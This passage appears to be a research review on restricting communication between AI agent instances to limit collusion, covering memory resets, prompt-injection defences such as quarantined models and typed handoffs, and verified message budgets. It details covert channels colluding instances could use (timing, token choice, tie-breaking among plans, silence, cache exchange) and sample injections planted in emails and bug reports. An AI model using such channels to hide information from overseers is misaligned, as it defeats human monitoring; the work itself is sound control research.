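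Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a new skill, predicting the output of a small random neural network. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the answers, compared with 92 per cent for its teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens; a student that saw only the tokens the teacher chose explained none of the variation. The probabilities carry far more information than the chosen tokens, so developers who want to limit such transfer could start by withholding them. That would not prevent all transfer, because a student trained only on chosen tokens still improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent accuracy at counting letters.

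The teachers in these experiments were not trying to signal, so the results don't show how much instances could send on purpose. But even as a side effect of training, filtered text can carry information about the model that wrote it, and developers can't assume otherwise. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reviews some countermeasures. One compares several datasets for the same task and suppresses traits that appear in only a minority of them, but it doesn't stop a model from learning a trait from any single dataset. Another adds the instruction that produced the trait to the training examples, which requires knowing what the trait is. Keeping a team's output out of its successors' training data is more reliable, though developers would lose a useful source of data.

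### Working out the same plan again

Even after a perfect memory reset, the next instance has the same weights, so it may well arrive at the same harmful plan if it gets a similar task. Limiting the note passed between instances could not prevent this, because the next instance would work out the plan itself.

Drexler's 2015 report partly answers this by distinguishing knowledge that a system can infer from knowledge that depends on how things happen to be. A system can rediscover a theorem by thinking, but it can't work out Chinese vocabulary without some contact with Chinese. Drexler argued that a specific plan for acting on the outside world must contain a lot of the second kind of knowledge. He also conceded that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from an informal sample of knowledge about the world. This difficulty matters more for current models, which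 learn a great deal about people, companies and computer security in training.

A reset still removes whatever the instance learned while working. Its successor won't know which reviewer let a mistake through, what password appeared in a file, or what another instance agreed to do. It also won't know how far a plan has progressed, unless it can tell from the state of the work. Resetting the instances may therefore achieve little if the operator leaves their shared files untouched.

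Resets are most effective against learning by trial and error. Suppose an instance needs to find one secret setting among 1,000, and each session allows one guess, after which the instance learns whether the guess was too high or too low. With memory, a sequence of instances can halve the range each time and finish within ten sessions. Without memory, instances guessing at random would need 1,000 sessions on average. But a note giving the successor its next guess would restore the whole advantage, and the note needs just under 10 bits.

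Fixed starting points also help testers. If every task begins from the same checkpoint, a harmful plan that comes from the weights should tend to recur in tests, as long as the instance can't tell it is being tested. An instance with months of accumulated private memory differs from the one testers examined. Fixed starting points don't fully answer the objection, since testers can miss a plan that appears only in rare circumstances, but a recurring plan is easier to catch than one that develops gradually across many sessions.

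### The price on long tasks

Clearing the context can improve an agent's work. In an account of how it built long-running coding agents, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too early when it estimated that its context was nearly full. Starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff solved this, but it made the software more complicated, used more tokens and added delay. The later Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so Anthropic dropped the resets. The handoffs had to contain everything the next agent needed, so they aren't an example of a reset that tightly limits what is passed on. This also suggests that developers won't keep resets for performance reasons alone once models work well without them.

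Removing an agent's memory, as a security reset would, usually worsens its performance. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps on 40 tasks chosen to represent a memory-intensive benchmark. Without the long-term memory that carried tips between sessions, the agent Agent-S2 solved 25 per cent of the tasks within three attempts instead of 45 per cent. Without its short-term memory as well, its success rate fell from 27.5 to 5 per cent, or from 11 tasks to 2. Resetting between tasks would cause only the first of these losses, so it matters a good deal when the operator resets memory.

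*HyMem* (2026) measures the effects of isolation and forgetting separately. Its agent hands difficult sub-tasks to an isolated reasoning module and keeps a structured memory of goals and milestones when its context is refreshed. Removing the isolated module made results worse on both BrowseComp-Plus (a test of web research) and GAIA (a test of general assistance), so isolation helped. Removing the memory cut the success rate from 63 to 54 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus and from 32 to 13.4 per cent on GAIA.

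Forgetting can also make an agent less obedient. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) notes that during a long task, earlier constraints and user preferences drop out of the active context, so later decisions depend on whether the agent can recall them. Operators can put standing rules into the checkpoint, where they reveal nothing about earlier tasks and so use none of the k bits, but a restriction that a user adds halfway through a task has to go into the note. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), advice from a second agent that kept no lasting record of the task improved results in some areas, but on airline bookings it led to worse results than no advice.

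Old memories can also mislead an agent. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) describes a maze-solving agent that kept a running summary of its experience. One version got steadily worse on a repeated maze until it did worse than an agent with no memory, and wiping the summary at every attempt removed the decline. By contrast, Anthropic reports that task completion rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal software company, once its agents could remember lessons between sessions. Harvey is a customer and was testing its own work, but the result indicates commercial pressure against strict resets.

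These studies mostly compare an agent that has its full memory with one that lacks all or part of it. They do not measure how performance falls as the note shrinks from thousands of bits to ten, which an operator would need to know to choose a cap. The loss is probably smallest when the finished product, such as a proved theorem, contains nearly everything the next instance needs. It is likely to be much larger in research or debugging, where the most useful thing to pass on is often a list of what has already failed and why.

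## Restricted message formats

An operator who caps what one instance can pass to another must also decide what form messages may take. A *restricted format* allows only listed values, such as a yes/no answer or one of ten options. Security researchers developed the best-tested of these formats to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI system will read. For example, an email might tell an assistant to delete its owner's other emails. Language models can't reliably tell such instructions apart from the owner's requests. Injection differs from collusion because the attacker is usually a person outside the system, but the engineering problem is similar. In both cases, one instance has to act on a message from another instance, which may be working against the operator.

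### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes building an assistant from two instances of a large language model (LLM). The *privileged* instance takes requests from the user and can use tools, such as sending email. The *quarantined* instance reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes it could misbehave at any moment. Ordinary software, called the *controller*, passes material between them.

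Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged instance requests the email, and the controller stores it under a label such as VAR1. The privileged instance then asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined instance, stores the summary as VAR2, and tells the privileged instance only that the summary is ready. The privileged instance then tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user. The privileged instance never sees the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in the email can't reach the instance that could carry it out.

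Willison's design works only if the privileged instance doesn't need to know what the text says. For example, it can't arrange a meeting time from an email it can't read. Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined instance could sort text into fixed categories and the controller could pass on the chosen category after checking that it was on the list. He still called the design "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through defeats it.

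*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned this exception into a general method. The developer first creates a field for each fact the privileged agent needs. The quarantined agent then reads the untrusted text and fills in the fields. Each field accepts only a whole number, a decimal number, a true/false value, or an option from a list the developer has vetted. Software enforces this format as the quarantined agent writes its answer. The privileged agent acts on the completed form, which the paper calls a *handoff*, and never sees the original text.

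A form can have several fields and can include lists up to some small maximum length. When only the user needs to read free text, the quarantined agent can still store it under a label, as in Willison's design. The method is secure against injection because neither a number nor a pre-approved phrase can contain an instruction the attacker wrote.

### Three trials

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three agents, each of which has to base its decisions on untrusted text.

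The shopping agent looked for products in a simulated store, where attackers could hide instructions in customer reviews. The quarantined agent scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and, separately, on its relevance. The privileged agent used the median scores and the number of reviews. The calendar agent arranged meetings by email with a recipient who might try to extract private details from the user's calendar. Its quarantined agent turned the emails into a list of one-hour slots. The bug-fixing agent worked from real bug reports, to which the researchers had added an instruction to create an unrelated file. Its quarantined agent passed on the location of the suspicious code and some facts about the bug.

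| Agent and model | Tests | Success without attack: ordinary agent → restricted agent | Attack success: ordinary agent → restricted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 500 requests, five trials each | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 100 email exchanges | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Bug fixing, Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports | 49.7% → 14.6% | 94.3% → 0% |
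| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 (revised version) | 180 reports from SWE-bench Lite | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The format didn't noticeably hurt performance in shopping or scheduling, where a few numbers or time slots contain most of what the agent needs. It made bug fixing much harder, because bug reports describe in prose what went wrong and what should have happened, and much of that doesn't fit into the fields. The restricted agent's performance on bug fixing fell by 35.1 percentage points in the first version of the experiment and by 23.3 in the revision. The revision used both a richer form and a different model, so the improvement may not be due to the form.

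The attacks failed because the format excludes them, so the zero success rates don't depend on how many attacks the researchers tried. The form can still contain false information. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares based on social media posts. An attacker could mislead it by posting many negative comments, without injecting any instruction. Similarly, a colluding reviewer could give bad code a high score, and the score would still be a valid entry in the form.

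### Types don't limit bits by themselves

A message format can stop injected instructions without limiting how much information passes through. A privileged agent has no reason to treat a 1,000-digit integer as a command, but the integer can carry about 3,320 bits, or roughly 415 characters of ordinary text, to a recipient that knows how to interpret it. An integer of unlimited length can carry any number of bits. Jacob and colleagues restrict the length of lists to prevent what they call decoding attacks, and their review scores have a fixed range, but their general definition of an integer includes every whole number. To limit the bits, a designer has to set a minimum and a maximum for each integer field.

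Fractional numbers need a limit on precision as well. The standard 64-bit format has about 2⁶² values between 0 and 1, so a field meant for a probability could carry up to 62 bits. Rounding the probability to a whole percentage leaves 101 values, or 6.7 bits. The controller should also rewrite every message in canonical form, so that spacing and field order carry no information.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data with its origin and type, and ranks the types by how much information they can hold. A true/false value ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. An operator can then refuse free text from an untrusted web page but let an important action depend on a yes/no answer drawn from it, since that answer gives the page only 1 bit of influence over the action. The guarantee doesn't cover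 what an observer could infer from timing or from the order in which the agent uses its tools.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the log₂ rule for noiseless channels to a filter between a language model and the software it controls. The filter replaces every request outside a declared set with the same refusal. Ten permitted requests and one refusal make 11 possible outputs, so each request can carry at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits.

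Type checking can also stop agents from passing information outside the restricted message. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) require an agent to act by writing programs, which a type checker examines before they run. If the developer declares that a program must return an integer and do nothing else, the checker rejects any program that tries to write a file or use the network. This complements a limit on the message itself, because an agent that can write files may be able to pass information through them instead. But it doesn't reduce how much information the message can carry, since a 64-bit integer can still hold 64 bits.

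Defenses against prompt injection also leave some channels unrestricted that a colluding team could use. Jacob and colleagues don't restrict what the privileged agent sends to the quarantined agent, because the quarantined agent has no power to act. This is reasonable if the privileged agent is trustworthy, but if the two agents might collude, the privileged agent could use this channel to pass on private facts or tell the quarantined agent how to fill in the form.

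The bug-fixing design has another such link. A planner agent reads the form and writes three plans in ordinary prose for the privileged agent. The plans are safe from injection because the planner has never seen the bug report, and they can't reveal more about the report than the form did. But the planner is an AI instance too, and it could fit plenty of its own information into several hundred words of prose. An operator worried about collusion would have to restrict that link as well.

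### Counting a bug-fixing message

Suppose the quarantined agent may name one file out of 4,096 and five line numbers, each from 1 to 1,024. The file can carry 12 bits and each line number 10, so the capacity of the message is

12 + (5 × 10) = 62 bits.

Neither the order of the line numbers nor any repetition helps to fix the bug. If the five numbers must be different and in ascending order, the number of possible lists falls to

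(1,024 × 1,023 × 1,022 × 1,021 × 1,020) / 120

because five different numbers can appear in 120 orders. These lists can carry about 43 bits, which brings the whole message down to about 55. The rule saves 7 bits without removing anything useful. Allowing the agent to list fewer than five lines would add less than 0.01 bits.

If each token left 2 bits of free choice, a 500-token free-text message could hide 1,000 bits, about 18 times as much as the form can carry in total. The 2-bit figure is a fairly modest assumption, given the estimate of several bits in the survey of agent security mentioned earlier. The form's limit doesn't depend on any such assumption about language.

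A more useful form takes more bits. In the revised version of the study by Jacob and colleagues, the quarantined agent chooses one of 52 bug types and one of three sizes of fix. It then lists regions of code, each with a file, a start line, an end line and one of eight roles, such as the suspected source of the bug. With the same files and line numbers as before, each region takes about 34 bits. Five different regions in a fixed order, plus the bug type and size of fix, take about 170 bits, three times as many as the simpler message. A quarantined judge, which has read the bug report, also picks the best of the planner's three plans, which adds at most 1.6 bits.

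Combining scores across reviews can reduce capacity without removing a field. A review with two scores from 0 to 10 can carry 6.9 bits, so ten reviews can carry 69 bits. If the controller passes on only the median of each score, the privileged agent receives at most 8.8 bits from the scores, however many reviews there are, plus a little from the number of reviews. This also makes the agent harder to mislead, since one extreme review barely moves a median.

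Limiting the length of a list has a similar effect. In the calendar experiment, a week has 63 one-hour slots, so a list of any number of them in date order would have a capacity of 63 bits. Limiting the list to five slots would reduce the capacity to about 23 bits, and five slots would probably still be enough to arrange a meeting.

The controller can check messages against such rules itself, or it can require a proof with each message, as in Tailor's protocol. Neither method shows whether 55 bits is few enough to prevent collusion.

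### What narrow messages cost

A short message can be enough if it contains the right fact. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which of two connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which was delivered. Both connectors are equally likely, so each agent correctly estimates a 50 per cent chance that they match. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, however many decimal places they use. If one agent instead sends a single bit identifying the connector it knows about, the other can tell whether the two match.

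In a fuller version of this test with 60 cases, Chu and Shen combined the agents' probability estimates by the best available formula and got 44 right. When a fixed rule passed on the product details instead, the agents got all 60 right. The probabilities left out facts that neither agent could recover. These results suggest that designers should first work out which facts the decision depends on, rather than choose a number as the format because it looks like a compact summary.

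Letting the recipient ask a question can save many more bits. Suppose one agent has a table of 1,024 yes/no entries and another needs one of them. If the first agent must send a single message without knowing which entry matters, it may need 1,024 bits to be sure of including the right one. If the second agent asks first, the question takes 10 bits and the answer takes 1.

Chu and Shen tested whether agents did better when the recipient could ask for what it needed, using tables of 16 and 64 entries and allowing 64 tokens of messages. The agents answered all 100 questions correctly when they could ask first, and 74 when the table's holder had to send entries in the prescribed format without knowing the question. A more compact code removed the difference, because the whole table then fitted into the message. With 1,024 entries, the recipient got all 25 questions right by asking, but only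 22 when it received the whole table in code. The latter score rose when the researchers gave it more room to reason. Asking was less reliable with the smaller model Gemma, which left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse than without asking.

This approach suits a limit on total information because it sends 11 bits instead of 1,024. But it requires a channel in each direction, and colluding instances could use both, so an operator would have to count the question as well as the answer.

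Agents also have to make good use of the bits they have. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) compares designed and learned codes for two-bit messages between cooperating agents. Two bits were enough for the task when the researchers designed the code, but the agents fell well short when they had to develop one through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). A developer who imposes a small limit and trains the team to cope may therefore conclude that the task needs more bits when a better code would be enough.

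Most tests of agent teams limit words instead of bits. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave teams decisions in law, finance, medicine and software, and identified the facts needed for each one. Across eight models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were spread among the team than when one model had them all. Agents already have difficulty sharing information, and a tight limit makes this worse. On legal tasks, raising the maximum message from 32 to 128 tokens increased success from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent, while 256 tokens brought no further gain. Operators could evidently impose some limit without lowering success, but if each token allows 2 bits of free choice, a 128-token message can still hide 256 bits.

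How much these restrictions hurt performance also depends on the model and the task. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) restricted the length or frequency of messages in four group tasks and found that cooperation and coordination generally declined. But in a trading game, agents using GPT-5.5 earned 335 with or without the restriction, and two versions of an agent using Claude 4.6 Sonnet improved from 285 and 305 to 335. Fewer messages may have meant less unproductive bargaining, although the earnings alone can't establish that.

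Limits can improve a team's work when some of its members are unreliable. In *TodyComm* (2026), agents in teams of six could exchange messages with only one or two others. Moderate limits preserved or improved accuracy and reduced the amount of text. When four of the six agents were adversarial, allowing each agent only one link improved accuracy substantially. Park and colleagues found that teams working on tax questions did better when they excluded messages from members who had no essential facts. These findings concern who can talk to whom, so they are weak evidence of how a team would perform with 55-bit messages on every link, but they show that an operator can remove some links before deciding how much information the rest should carry.

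### Exchanging internal states instead of text

Other researchers are trying to let models pass more information to one another. A language model keeps a *key-value cache*, a large set of numbers that represents the text it has processed so far. When one model sends another a written message, it has to reduce its internal state to words, and the second model has to build a new state from them. Some recent systems instead send all or part of the cache directly.

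In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu, Min and colleagues call text a "low-bandwidth medium" and treat this as a fault to correct. They trained a separate network to translate one model's cache into a form another could use. In their main tests, this method raised average accuracy by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points over text messages, depending on the sending model, and was about 2.5 times as fast on average. The receiving model in those tests had only 0.6 billion parameters, so the gains may differ for the much larger models that companies use in agent teams. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) goes further with LatentMAS, a system in which agents use internal states for intermediate reasoning as well as communication.

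A model's cache can carry far more information per token than text can. A text token from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry at most 17 bits. If a model has 36 layers and each stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per token, its cache holds almost 1.2 million bits per token. Much of that may be redundant or unusable by the recipient, but an operator who wants a guaranteed limit can't assume so without proof.

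More efficient versions of these systems still send far more information than a restricted form would allow. The system in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache from only one layer, which in the example above would still be about 33,000 bits per token. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) shrank the translating network from 956 to 13 megabytes and designed it for agents that have read different texts, a case Cache-to-Cache doesn't handle well. Their method was 8.5 times as fast as communication by text in early experiments, which gives developers a commercial reason to adopt such channels even where accuracy hardly changes.

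The benefit to accuracy may be smaller than it appears. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether the receiving agent uses the information in the cache by replacing the right cache with one from a different question. LatentMAS worked very well when the receiver needed facts that only the sender had seen. One model answered every question correctly with the right cache, but only 23 to 25 per cent when the sender had seen irrelevant facts, which is about the rate expected from guessing among four options.

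On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could work out the answer alone, the main family of models scored at most 2.8 points higher with the right cache than with the wrong one. On a set of medical questions, blanking the cache reduced accuracy by 14.7 points, while swapping in another question's cache reduced it by only 0.4. The receiver benefited from having a normal cache, but hardly at all from what the sender had worked out about the question. Cheng and colleagues also found no sign that Cache-to-Cache's published translator passed on private facts.

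For tasks of this kind, a developer could restrict agents to text, or to something narrower, and lose mainly speed. The case for a wide channel is stronger when one agent holds a lot of information that another needs, but that is also when a colluding sender has the most information to pass on. Sending caches raises the channel's capacity and leaves no transcript that a person can read directly, so operators lose the ordinary defence of reviewing messages. An operator who limits communication by counting tokens or checking form fields would have to prohibit cache exchanges altogether, because they bypass both controls.

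## Information budgets enforced on every message

A restricted format protects an operator only if every message has to use it, and even then the total leak can grow with each message. A budget therefore needs a check that every message must pass and a way to add up how much the accepted messages could have leaked. CLBC, Tailor's protocol, is the most explicit attempt to provide both. Under CLBC, a message reaches other instances only after a small program, the *verifier*, has accepted it. The verifier rejects any message that breaks one of its fixed rules. Because it applies these rules instead of judging whether a message looks suspicious, the operator can work out beforehand how much information the accepted messages could carry.

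### What the verifier checks

An instance submits an *envelope*, which holds the message's text, metadata, tool calls and timing, along with any actions that affect the instances' shared environment. The envelope also records the choice behind the message. For example, a reviewer might choose a verdict, a priority and a next step, each from a fixed list. Fixed software turns that choice into text, so the instance controls the content but not the wording.

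The verifier first puts the envelope into canonical form. Suppose a message has three fields that could appear in any order, and one of them refers to a tool that has two names. The order could carry up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits and the name up to 1 bit. Canonical form permits only one order and one name, which removes all 3.6 bits without changing the content.

The verifier then checks that the envelope cites the current rules, uses the right random numbers, follows on from the last accepted message, contains a permitted choice, has every field in canonical form and comes with a valid proof. If any check fails, the verifier rejects the envelope and records a code for the reason.

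CLBC checks the random numbers because language models normally pick their words partly at random. An instance that could redraw without limit might produce 1,024 drafts and submit the one it preferred. That choice could carry 10 bits even if every draft were harmless. CLBC takes its random numbers from a public source and ties them to the transcript so far, so the instance gets one draw that it did not choose and that others can check.

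To link the messages, each envelope includes a *hash* of the transcript so far, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the transcript is altered. If someone edits, drops or reorders an accepted message, the later hashes no longer match. This also catches well-meant changes, such as a translation or redaction made after the check. Tailor treats any such step as a serious design defect unless the edited message goes through the verifier again, and applies the same rule to corrections by human reviewers.

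Finally, the proof shows that the message follows from the permitted input, the public random numbers and the recorded choice. Without it, the verifier would have to trust the sender's account of how the message was produced. The proof can be cryptographic, or it can be an attestation, which is a signed statement from secure hardware about the program it ran.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured how well a similar check on random numbers limits an attacker who controls a company's server and hides the model's weights in its ordinary answers. A separate, trusted server replays the answers with the same random seed and tests whether an honest run could have produced each token. For a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information the attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent. They estimated that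 stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The attacker can still hide some information because the check has to tolerate slight differences between runs of the same computation.

Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme offers no defence if leaking is the model's intended behaviour. Colluding instances present this problem. An instance can use the prescribed random numbers and still let a hidden fact in its context affect its answer, so the operator also has to limit the instance's choices.

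### Adding up the leaks

Tailor's main theorem gives an upper limit on the leak from a whole conversation. Let S be the hidden fact, A the information the instances are allowed to use, and R the public random numbers. At turn t, Z_t is the sender's recorded choice and E_t is the accepted envelope. Then

I(S; E₁, …, E_T | A, R) ≤ Σ I(S; Z_t | C_t) + Σ r_t

where C_t stands for A, R and all the earlier envelopes, and r_t is the most that the residual channels can leak in that turn. The first sum covers the permitted choices and the second covers the residual channels that the operator has declared.

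The proof starts from the fact that the information a series of messages reveals is the sum of what each message adds to those before it. For example, if the hidden fact is whether two tossed coins match, seeing one coin reveals nothing about it, but then seeing the other reveals 1 bit. Once C_t is known, the envelope depends only on Z_t and U_t, Tailor's symbol for anything else that can vary, such as timing. The envelope therefore reveals at most what Z_t reveals plus what U_t adds, and the operator has declared that U_t adds at most r_t. Summing over the turns gives the theorem.

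By the same reasoning, if turn t can leak at most b_t bits given everything before it, the conversation can leak at most b₁ + b₂ + … + b_T bits. The messages don't have to be independent, so this limit holds even if the colluders adapt to each other's replies. Suppose each message is a choice among 16 options, which can carry 4 bits, and the operator allows 1 more bit per message for residual channels. At 5 bits a turn, a budget of 100 bits lasts 20 turns. Even a limit of 0.06 bits a turn would allow 60 bits over 1,000 turns.

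An operator also has to count silence as a possible signal. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Silence adds a seventeenth outcome to the 16 options and raises the limit from 4 to 4.09 bits. Tailor's theorem covers only accepted messages. If other instances could also see the six rejection codes, there would be 23 outcomes and the limit would be 4.52 bits, so the operator should hide the codes from them.

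The weakest part of the theorem is r_t. Tailor divides the residual channels into timing, tools, choice of tokens and the shared environment, and the operator has to supply a limit for each, which the proof takes as given. Suppose the operator declares 0.1 bits a turn for timing, but the recipient can tell eight different delays apart. Timing can then carry up to 3 bits a turn, so 100 turns could leak 300 bits instead of 10. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption would be false, so the guarantee would not apply. The guarantee also fails if the operator overlooks a channel, and finding such channels requires separate tests of the running system.

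The other sum is zero if the rules fully determine Z_t from the permitted input and the public random numbers, because anyone who knows both can predict the choice and learns nothing from seeing it. This is a version of Lampson's masking, so it is equally unsuitable when the operator needs an instance's own judgement.

### When several answers are equally good

If the rules let an instance choose among M plans and the recipient can see which one it chose, the choice can carry log₂ M bits. Tailor presents this as a lower bound on the leak, but it is also the upper bound, because M equally likely states have an entropy of exactly log₂ M bits. Mistakes by the recipient would make the leak slightly smaller.

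Canonical form doesn't help here, because the plans differ in substance. If the message with three fields also had to name one of eight acceptable plans, it could carry 6.6 bits before the verifier put it into canonical form and 3 bits afterwards. Long pieces of work can carry far more. A computer program with 200 places where either of two solutions would work has 2²⁰⁰ acceptable versions, so it can carry 200 bits.

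Tailor's remedy is a fixed rule for breaking ties. The rule might list the eight plans in a standard order and use a public random number to pick one, which would reduce the 3 bits to zero. But the instance must not control which plans are on the list. If it could choose any eight of 20 acceptable plans and the recipient saw the list, that choice could carry almost 17 bits.

The plans also have to be equally good. If some are better than others, a random pick will sometimes select a worse one. An operator who instead lets the instance choose the best plan gives it back the choice that random selection was meant to remove. This is a serious limitation, because people use AI for planning largely to get its judgement about which plan is best.

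One researcher has suggested dealing with this problem in stages, for AI systems that have to prove their answers correct. If a problem provably has only one solution, the answer cannot carry a hidden message. If the solutions differ only in something like the order of their parts, software can convert them to a standard form. Where that is too difficult, users could ask for one step at a time without seeing the whole solution. Most real problems would still have many solutions, and the researcher would prove an upper limit on their number and hold the remaining capacity for hidden messages to perhaps 2 bits a day. Another participant in the discussion expected the computation required to rise steeply as the leak approached zero, and thought one bit per sentence was a more realistic limit, which would still allow 1,000 bits in a 1,000-sentence answer.

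Nobody has a comparable guarantee for ordinary prose. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as open problems whether theory can set a limit on what a model hides in natural language and whether paraphrasing can come with a proven bound. CLBC avoids the difficulty by having fixed software write the text, so it only works for tasks where choosing from a list is enough.

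### Tests with fixed programs and small models

Tailor's strict tests used deterministic programs, so they mainly show whether the verifier enforces its own rules. In these tests, the decoder did no better than guessing, and the lowest usefulness score was 0.886. Tailor's other tests used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, separately and together. They covered six families of tasks, each with seven random seeds.

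The results for five of the families appear below. The decoder's advantage is how much more often it identified the hidden state than it would have by always guessing the most likely state.

| Task family | Decoder's advantage | Exact success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.024 | 92.0% | 0.90 |
| Group decisions | 0.036 | 98.2% | 0.92 |
| Tool use | 0.131 | 60.1% | 0.70 |
| Negotiation | 0.345 | 84.2% | 0.92 |
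| Planning | 0.345 | 67.0% | 0.72 |

These are poor results for planning and negotiation. If the hidden state were a fair coin toss, an advantage of 0.345 would mean the decoder guessed right about 85 per cent of the time and learned about 0.38 bits from each guess. The pattern fits the log₂ M result, since plans and bargaining positions usually leave many acceptable alternatives. Negotiation also scored as high on usefulness as group decisions did, so an operator who watched only the quality of the work would not notice the difference.

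Tailor also compared six simpler ways of handling messages:

| Method | Decoder's advantage | Exact success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form, without proofs | 0.000 | 83.3% | 0.900 |
| Overseer that applies fixed rules | 0.000 | 68.8% | 0.806 |
| Cleaning up messages | 0.181 | 74.8% | 0.800 |
| Paraphrasing messages | 0.241 | 59.7% | 0.704 |
| Logging messages without blocking any | 0.315 | 62.5% | 0.705 |
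| Raw messages | 0.315 | 62.5% | 0.705 |

Logging made no difference, and paraphrasing reduced the decoder's advantage by only about a quarter. The fixed form did best on every measure. Its lead in usefulness is partly due to the scoring, which counted correct formatting and following the rules as well as finished work, but it also had the highest rate of exact success.

The comparison has no row for the full protocol, and a fixed form alone reduced the decoder's advantage to zero. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that proofs, public random numbers and chained transcripts reduce the leak further. The reason to use them is to stop attacks that a form can't, such as an instance redrawing its answer or changing a message after the check. The decoder also did slightly better on planning and negotiation than on average with raw messages. The two sets of tests may have used different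 tasks or settings, so this comparison is rough, but it gives operators little reason to trust the protocol with planning.

In a further test, Tailor ran an automated search for effective ways to collude, and the decoder's advantage never exceeded 0.05. The worst-case leak in the same test was 2.585 bits, or log₂ 6, which is all the information in a choice among six equally likely states. A decoder that received all of it would have an advantage of 0.83, so the 2.585 bits may measure how much choice was available rather than how much information got through.

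A low decoder score is only weak evidence against a leak, because a different decoder might succeed. Small leaks also take many trials to detect. By Tailor's rule of thumb, the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage. For a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, that suggests on the order of 1,200 trials to detect an advantage of 0.05 and 30,000 to detect one of 0.01.

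Small samples can also make a leak look larger than it is, because they tend to produce estimates of mutual information that are too high. Metere subtracts a standard correction for this bias. With six hidden states and six possible guesses, the correction is about 18 bits divided by the number of trials. With about 280 trials, this bias alone would be enough to produce a reading of 0.0636 bits, the figure from Tailor's strict tests, even if nothing had leaked.

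Finally, both models are much smaller and less capable than those companies use for long agent tasks. More capable models might follow the rules with less loss of quality, but they might also be better at finding channels the operator has missed. Tailor limits the conclusions to the models and tasks tested.

### A budget based on estimates

Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, proposes a different kind of budget for messages that an agent sends to the outside world. Software rewrites each message to remove places where information could be hidden, estimates how many hidden bits it could still carry, and adds that estimate to a running total for the message's destination. Once the total reaches its limit, the software delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

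The allowance refills over time, so the ledger limits the rate of information flow, not the total. The charges also depend on how well the software recognises hidden content, whereas CLBC counts the messages its rules permit.

Metere tested the system against 15 ways of hiding information in text, images and sound. With every defence switched on, the measured leak fell to zero for 14 of them and to a stated limit for the other. In the default setting, which only logs some kinds of suspicious text, leaks through text fell by an average of 60.2 per cent. The main tests on text used 20 trials per method. The results cover only the 15 methods Metere tried, so the system might not stop others.

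Metere's approach lets agents keep writing ordinary prose, so an operator could use it on links where a fixed form would ruin the work. But the operator should treat its ledger as a warning system, because it doesn't provide the guarantee that comes from counting permitted messages.

### The cost of proofs

CLBC took a median of 27.53 seconds per turn with a proof for every message. Nearly all of that time goes into producing the proof, since checking it is quick. A conversation of 100 messages would add about 46 minutes to the models' own working time.

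The delay would be a much greater problem for a large team with a single transcript. If each proof had to wait for the previous message, only about 3,750 messages would fit into the 28.7 hours of Anthropic's Fermat run, or fewer than four for each of the 1,000 instances. An operator could keep a separate transcript for each link and run the proofs in parallel, but would then have to add up the leaks across all the links.

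Tailor's faster option is to prove every sixth turn. Unproved turns took a median of 0.327 milliseconds, so the average falls to about 4.6 seconds a turn. The verifier still applies its other checks to every message, but between proofs it has to rely on the sender's account of how the message was produced. A fixed schedule would reveal which messages will go without proof, so it would be safer to select messages for proof at random after the instance has submitted them. If each message had a one-in-six chance of selection, a single invalid message would be missed 83 per cent of the time, and ten would all be missed 16 per cent of the time. Tailor recommends proving every turn for high-security work that can wait and proving occasional turns for interactive systems.

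Proofs are getting cheaper. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves a language model's entire computation was done correctly, including its random choices, which come from a seed that the server did not pick. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6 cents. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 40 to 64 times as long per parameter and token.

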